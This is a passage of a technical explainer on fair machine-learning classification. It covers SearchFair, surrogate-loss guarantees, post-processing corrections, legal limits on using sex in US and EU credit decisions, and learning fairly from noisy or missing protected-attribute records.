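On CelebA, the task was to predict from descriptions of photographs whether a celebrity was smiling. The linear constraint brought the relaxed measure close to zero, but the true gap between men and women fell by only four points. SearchFair, Lohaus and colleagues' own method, almost closed the true gap while leaving the relaxed measure high, showing that the relaxed measure was a poor proxy for the true gap.

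The COMPAS result has a different cause: the model overfitted the constraint. The constraint required the relaxed measure to be zero on the training data, but it was 0.53 on the test data, so even a perfect relaxation might have failed. On Communities and Crime, which has only about 2,000 records, SearchFair did no better than the linear constraint.

The results also depended on how the researchers chose other settings. In the main experiments, they chose the settings that were most accurate in cross-validation. When they instead chose the fairest settings with at least 90% of the best accuracy, the linear constraint did about as well as SearchFair on most datasets, though it still failed on CelebA with a linear model. Much of the difference in the main results therefore comes from model complexity, which a careful user could control.

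In an example from *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024), Zafar and colleagues' convex approximations led to solutions close to the useless one of scoring everyone zero, whereas a tighter convex relaxation balanced fairness and accuracy better. But constraints closer to the true criterion tended to put many people's scores near zero, where a small change in a person's features reverses the decision, and this made the models perform poorly on new data.

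### Searching for the right penalty

SearchFair keeps a convex relaxation but does not rely on its value to judge fairness. It trains a model by minimizing

training loss + λ × relaxed gap + β × size of the weights.

The relaxed gap is signed, so it rewards the learner for moving decisions towards one group. For example, the model might favour men at λ = 0, favour them less as λ grows, and eventually favour women. Lohaus and colleagues proved that under mild technical conditions the true gap changes continuously with λ, so if it is positive at one value of λ and negative at another, it is zero somewhere in between.

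The method finds that point by bisection. Suppose the true gap is 20 points in favour of men at λ = 0 and 10 points in favour of women at λ = 1. The method trains a model at λ = 0.5 and measures its true gap. If the gap still favours men, it tries 0.75 next, and otherwise 0.25. Ten steps narrow the range for λ to a width of about 0.001. The relaxation only has to push decisions in the right direction, because the method uses the measured rates to determine when to stop.

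This gives a model that is fair up to sampling error but not necessarily accurate. On COMPAS, SearchFair's error rate in the table's setting was 38%, compared with 33% without a constraint and 46% for a constant prediction. Bisection also works for only one gap at a time. Equalized odds has two gaps and would require two penalties, and even if each gap changes sign separately, there may be no setting where both are zero. A non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues was about as fair as SearchFair in these experiments.

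### When a surrogate leads to the right decisions

A surrogate is a smooth function that a learner minimizes in place of the target quantity. Statisticians know when this works for ordinary classification. Minimizing the hinge or logistic loss over all possible scores gives the same decisions as minimizing the error rate. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) extends this theory to objectives that combine error with unfairness, for demographic parity and equal opportunity. Its results partly justify the covariance approach.

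One of their examples is the demographic parity constraint of Zafar and colleagues, written as a penalty. The bank minimizes

average logistic loss + λ · cov(A, R),

with A = 1 for women and 0 for men. Let η be an applicant's probability of repaying, p the probability that someone with the same features is a woman, and π the share of women among all applicants. The score that minimizes this objective is positive exactly when

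η > 1/2 + λ(p − π).

This is also the best possible rule for the true objective, which uses actual errors and the gap in approval rates instead of the logistic loss and the covariance. So although the covariance may be a poor measure of the gap, penalizing it can still lead to the right decisions.

For this to work, the two surrogates must be compatible. Song and colleagues give three conditions on their slopes at a score of zero, where the decision changes. One condition, which is new to fairness problems, is that the difference between the slopes for the two outcomes in the accuracy term must equal the difference between the slopes for the two groups in the fairness term. In the example, both differences are −1. If the fairness term were twice as steep, the learner would find the best rule for a penalty of 2λ instead of λ.

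Woodworth et al. also bound the error from imperfect training. If the surrogate objective is within s of its minimum, the true objective is within √(s/2) of its own. To guarantee a true objective within 0.01 of its minimum with this bound, the learner must bring the surrogate within 0.0002 of its minimum.

The guarantee holds only if λ is small enough that η − λ(p − π) stays between 0 and 1 for every applicant. Otherwise the learner can keep lowering the objective by pushing some scores towards infinity, and no best score exists. Suppose half of the applicants are women and the bank uses sex as a feature. The cutoff for women is 1/2 + λ/2, and λ/2 must be smaller than the lowest repayment probability of any woman. If one woman has only a 3% chance of repaying, the cutoff for women can rise from 50% to no more than 53%. With better data, the bank can identify more people who are almost certain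 to default, which makes the limit tighter. For some standard models, such as those with unbounded Gaussian features, the largest permitted λ is zero.

The results of Song and colleagues do not contradict those of Lohaus and colleagues, because the two groups study different uses of the covariance. Song and colleagues prove that minimizing a penalized objective gives the best decisions for a chosen λ, assuming that the score can be any function of the features. They do not prove that the true gap is zero when the covariance is, which is what a constraint assumes. Their proof also does not cover a linear score too simple to express the best rule, or one fitted to little data. In their simulations, the learner received the true probabilities η and p as inputs, so a simple weighted sum of them was enough. A bank that follows their theory still has to find the λ that closes the true gap, which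 SearchFair can do.

Woodworth et al. tested the method on 150,000 real credit records, predicting serious delinquency and comparing borrowers under 25 with older ones. Equal opportunity here means detecting the same share of future defaulters in each age group. With no penalty, a support vector machine, which is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, had a gap of 12.7 points. At a penalty weight of λ = 0.9, the gap fell to 0.15 points and the weighted error barely changed, but at λ = 2 the gap rose to 48.9 points. The hinge loss can offset the penalty only up to a fixed strength, and beyond that the penalty kept pushing the scores in one direction.

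The figure of 0.15 points is more precise than the data allow. Borrowers under 25 made up 2.2% of the defaulters, or about 217 people. A detection rate of around 36% measured on so few people has a margin of error of more than six points either way. The researchers also chose λ = 0.9 because the measured gap was smallest there.

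## When the protected attribute is missing or may not be used

The methods so far assume that the bank knows which group its past applicants belong to, and some also need the group of each new applicant. The two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues needs both:

| Stage | Whose A the bank needs | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, constrained training | Past applicants in S₁ | Measuring each candidate rule's gap |
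| Step 2, fitting the correction | Past applicants in S₂ | Choosing the four probabilities p_ŷa |
| Step 2, deciding | Every new applicant | Finding the probability that applies |

The rule from step 1 can use X alone. A bank that may not look at A when it decides could still randomize that rule's answers, but only with the same two probabilities for men and women, p₁ for people the rule approves and p₀ for people it refuses. Each gap then becomes

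new gap = (p₁ − p₀) × old gap,

so it shrinks only as the decisions come closer to a lottery. To bring the original rule in the loan example from a gap of 27.5 points down to 10, the bank would have to approve 64% of the people the rule refuses. It would then make 256 errors per 1,000 applicants, compared with 200 for a correction that uses sex and meets the same tolerance.

Such a bank is better off skipping step 2 and using all its data in step 1. The gap it can guarantee then grows with the complexity of H. The method of Cotter and colleagues avoids most of that growth by setting the fairness penalties on a second dataset. The model it produces does not need A for new applicants.

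Without the protected attribute A, a useful fair rule may not exist. In the guarantor example from *Attainability and Optimality*, the best fair rule treats men and women with the same paperwork differently and classifies 60% of applicants correctly. If the bank may use only the guarantor, it must ignore that too to be exactly fair, and it then classifies only 50% correctly.

### What the law allows

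In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's sex, race, colour, religion or national origin, with exceptions that include required monitoring of mortgage lending and voluntary self-tests. According to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a guide from the US deposit insurer, the FDIC, no system for evaluating creditworthiness may consider these characteristics. US lenders therefore cannot carry out step 2 or set separate cutoffs for men and women.

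It is less clear whether the law permits Step 1. The rule that Step 1 produces never uses the applicant's sex, but the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* bars lenders from considering self-test data when they evaluate creditworthiness, and training a model on such data might count as considering it.

An April 2026 CFPB rule, described in the agency's *12 CFR Part 1002*, stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes. Under the rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover neutral practices with unequal effects, which gives lenders less legal reason to equalize error rates. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act.

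The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies credit scoring as high-risk. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems process especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also requires safeguards, such as deleting the data afterwards. This permission fits the procedure's training stages better than it fits looking up each new applicant's ethnicity, which the article does not expressly authorize.

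### Learning from deliberately noisy reports

Mozannar and colleagues considered a bank that never sees A but may ask for a scrambled version of it. They set aside whether the law would permit this. Their method uses randomized response, a survey technique from 1965. Each applicant reports their true group with probability π and otherwise reports the other group. The bank stores only the report, Z.

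With π = 75%, a woman is three times as likely as a man to be reported as "woman", so a single report is weak evidence of a person's gender. In general, the scheme is ε-locally differentially private, meaning that no report is more than e^ε times as likely from one group as from the other. For two groups, π = e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so π = 75% gives an ε of about 1.1.

If a rule ignores Z, it satisfies equalized odds for the reported groups exactly when it does so for the true groups. Each reported group is a mixture of men and women, so if men and women with the same outcome have equal approval rates, every mixture has that rate too. But if the rates differ, mixing hides part of the difference. With Q_yz for the share of the population with outcome y and report z,

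gap between reported groups = true gap × (2π − 1)·P_y0·P_y1 / (Q_y0·Q_y1).

A bank that treated Z as if it were A would therefore underestimate its own unfairness.

### Recovering the true rates

Suppose the bank has 4,000 past applicants in the same proportions as the loan example, and 1,200 of them defaulted. The original rule approved 100 of the 800 men who defaulted (12.5%) and 160 of the 400 women who did (40%). With π = 75%, the bank would on average see this:

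| Report, among defaulters | People | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" | 700 | 115 | 16.4% |
| "Woman" | 500 | 145 | 29.0% |

The apparent gap is 12.6 points instead of 27.5. To undo the mixing, the bank solves two equations for the true numbers of men, M, and women, W:

0.75M + 0.25W = 700 and 0.25M + 0.75W = 500.

The solution is M = 800 and W = 400. Replacing the right-hand sides with 115 and 145 gives 100 approved men and 160 approved women, so the bank recovers the rates of 12.5% for men and 40% for women without learning anyone's sex.

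(In a small sample, the inversion can give rates below 0 or above 1. Mozannar and colleagues correct this in a way that also forces the groups' rates to add up to 1, although rates of different groups have no reason to do so. Capping each rate at 0 and 1 would be enough.)

### The price in data

The inversion magnifies sampling error as well as the gap. For a rule whose rates are nearly equal, the normal approximation shows that the bank needs

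Q_y0·Q_y1 / ((2π − 1)²·P_y0·P_y1)

times as many applicants as it would if it knew A. For defaulters in the loan example, this gives:

| Chance that a report is true | ε | Apparent gap if the true gap is 27.5 points | Applicants needed, relative to knowing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 21.1 points | 1.6 times |
| 75% | 1.1 | 12.6 points | 4.4 times |
| 60% | 0.4 | 4.9 points | 28 times |
| 55% | 0.2 | 2.4 points | 112 times |

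With the example's 1,000 applicants and π = 75%, the margin of error for the false positive gap grows from about 11 points to about 23.

Errors in the reported attribute do the most damage to estimates for rare combinations of group and outcome. If women who repay are 5% of applicants and men who repay are 45%, three quarters of the repayers who report "woman" are men, and the bank needs about nine times as much data as it would with the true groups.

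The formal guarantee requires a far larger sample. In Mozannar and colleagues' bound, the required sample grows with C⁴/(min P_ya)⁴, where C = e^ε/(e^ε − 1) increases as privacy gets stronger. To measure a gap to within ten points with 95% confidence, when π = 75% and the smallest cell is 5%, the bound requires about 3.7 billion applicants, compared with 46,000 under Woodworth and colleagues' Lemma 2 when A is known. Most of the difference comes from the proof, which treats every record as though it could move the estimate as much as the most influential one.

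### The two-step procedure with noisy reports

In step 1, Mozannar and colleagues use the game from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* to train a mixture of rules that use only X, with Z in place of A in the fairness constraint. In step 2 they choose an approval probability p_ŷz for each combination of the rule's answer and the reported group. A woman reports "man" a quarter of the time, so her actual chance of approval is

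0.75 × (probability for reported women) + 0.25 × (probability for reported men).

The bank combines these chances with the recovered rates of the step 1 rule to calculate the true group rates of any correction. It again finds the best correction by solving a small linear program. As in the original procedure, the fairness guarantee does not depend on the complexity of H, but noise now weakens both the fairness and error bounds.

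Noise reduces accuracy even with unlimited data, because the bank can no longer treat men and women as differently as it would like. The best exact correction of the original rule makes 236 errors per 1,000 applicants when the bank knows A, and about 262 when π = 75%.

This also exposes a flaw in the proof by Mozannar and colleagues. They reuse Lemma 4, by which an exact correction raises the error rate by at most the rule's gap, but that limit can fail when the correction has to rely on Z. For example, the earlier rule makes no errors on men, who are 99% of applicants, and misclassifies 10% of women. Its gap is 10 points, but with π = 75% the best fair correction misclassifies 13.6% of all applicants, an increase of 13.5 points. The error bound probably needs another factor of C, which is 1.5 here.

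New applicants must also supply a report, so the method does not help a lender that is not allowed to ask about sex. US regulators would probably treat a request for a scrambled answer as asking about sex.

### Correcting with inaccurate records

Sometimes the bank can learn each new applicant's group reliably, but its old records are full of mistakes. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, asked whether Hardt and colleagues' correction still helps if the bank fits it on the faulty records and then applies it using the true A. They proved that neither gap grows if two conditions hold:

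- Among people with the same outcome and true group, mistakes in the records are independent of the predictor's answers.
- For each outcome, the share of men whose records are wrong and the share of women whose records are wrong add up to at most 100%, and neither share is itself 100%.

The second condition is mild. It would hold even if the records were wrong for 30% of men and 60% of women. If these two error rates add up to less than 100%, any gap the predictor has shrinks.

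In the loan example, random mistakes make the correction weaker:

| Records of sex that are wrong | True positive gap | False positive gap | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 0 points | 236 |
| 10% | 2.6 points | 5.7 points | 227 |
| 25% | 6.9 points | 13.8 points | 211 |
| 50% | 15 points | 27.5 points | 180 |

Mistakes in the protected attribute make the two recorded groups look more alike, so the correction changes fewer decisions and the error rate of the predictions falls. At a 50% mistake rate, the recorded groups are indistinguishable and the correction does nothing. Awasthi and colleagues proved that when the four combinations of group and true outcome are equally large and mistakes are equally common in each, the error rate never exceeds that of a correction fitted on true records. In their simulations of other cases, it was occasionally higher, usually by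 a negligible amount.

The independence condition matters more, because a bank can violate it without noticing. Suppose the balanced rule is exactly fair, but half of the 80 repaying women it refused are recorded as men. All other records are correct, so only 10% of repaying women are recorded wrongly. The recorded true positive rates are then 240/340, or 71%, for men and 320/360, or 89%, for women. The correction lowers the women's recorded rate to match the men's. This reduces the women's actual rate from 80% to about 64% and leaves the men's at 80%, a gap of more than 15 points.

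Awasthi and colleagues found the same danger in real data. When they changed the recorded group only for people the predictor misclassified, the gaps on the Adult dataset grew sharply even at moderate levels of error. The bank could make such mistakes if it guesses sex from features that its predictor also uses.

Awasthi and colleagues also tested correction with guessed attributes on 1,885 people in a survey of drug use. A classifier guessed each person's gender from two personality scores and was wrong 40% of the time. For a predictor of amphetamine use, correcting with these guesses reduced the gender gap among users from 8.5 to 7.6 points and the gap among non-users from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the gap among non-users rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points. The researchers think the small sample caused this increase, since correcting with the true gender also widened that gap.

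### Groups that people choose not to report

A bank may also have accurate records of the protected attribute for only some applicants, because the rest declined to give it. Mozannar and colleagues propose training on everyone's outcomes but measuring unfairness only on the applicants who answered. The error bound then depends on the size of the whole sample, while the fairness bound depends on the smaller number who answered.

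Measuring the rates only on people who state their group works if the chance of answering depends only on the outcome and the group. If it also depends on the features, the measured rates can be badly wrong. Suppose 400 women would repay a loan, and a bank's rule approves the 200 with high incomes and refuses the 200 with low incomes. Their true positive rate is 50%. If 80% of the high earners state their sex but only 20% of the low earners do, the bank measures a rate of 80% (160 of the 200 women who answered), and more data would not correct the error.

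If nobody has answered, the bank can use a proxy. One common method in the United States estimates race from a person's surname and address. Mozannar and colleagues show that estimating the probability of group membership from the features alone generally gives the wrong rates for equalized odds, however large the sample. The probability must also depend on whether the person repaid, because the share of women among applicants with the same features can differ between repayers and defaulters. If these probabilities are accurate, the bank can weight each past applicant by the probability that the applicant is a woman and get the right group rates in a large enough sample. But to estimate the probabilities, it normally needs to know the true group of some people.

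*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) bounds how unfair a model can be to the true groups when it is fair to the recorded ones. It also proposes two training methods that use robust optimization, which guards against a range of possible errors instead of assuming the records are correct.
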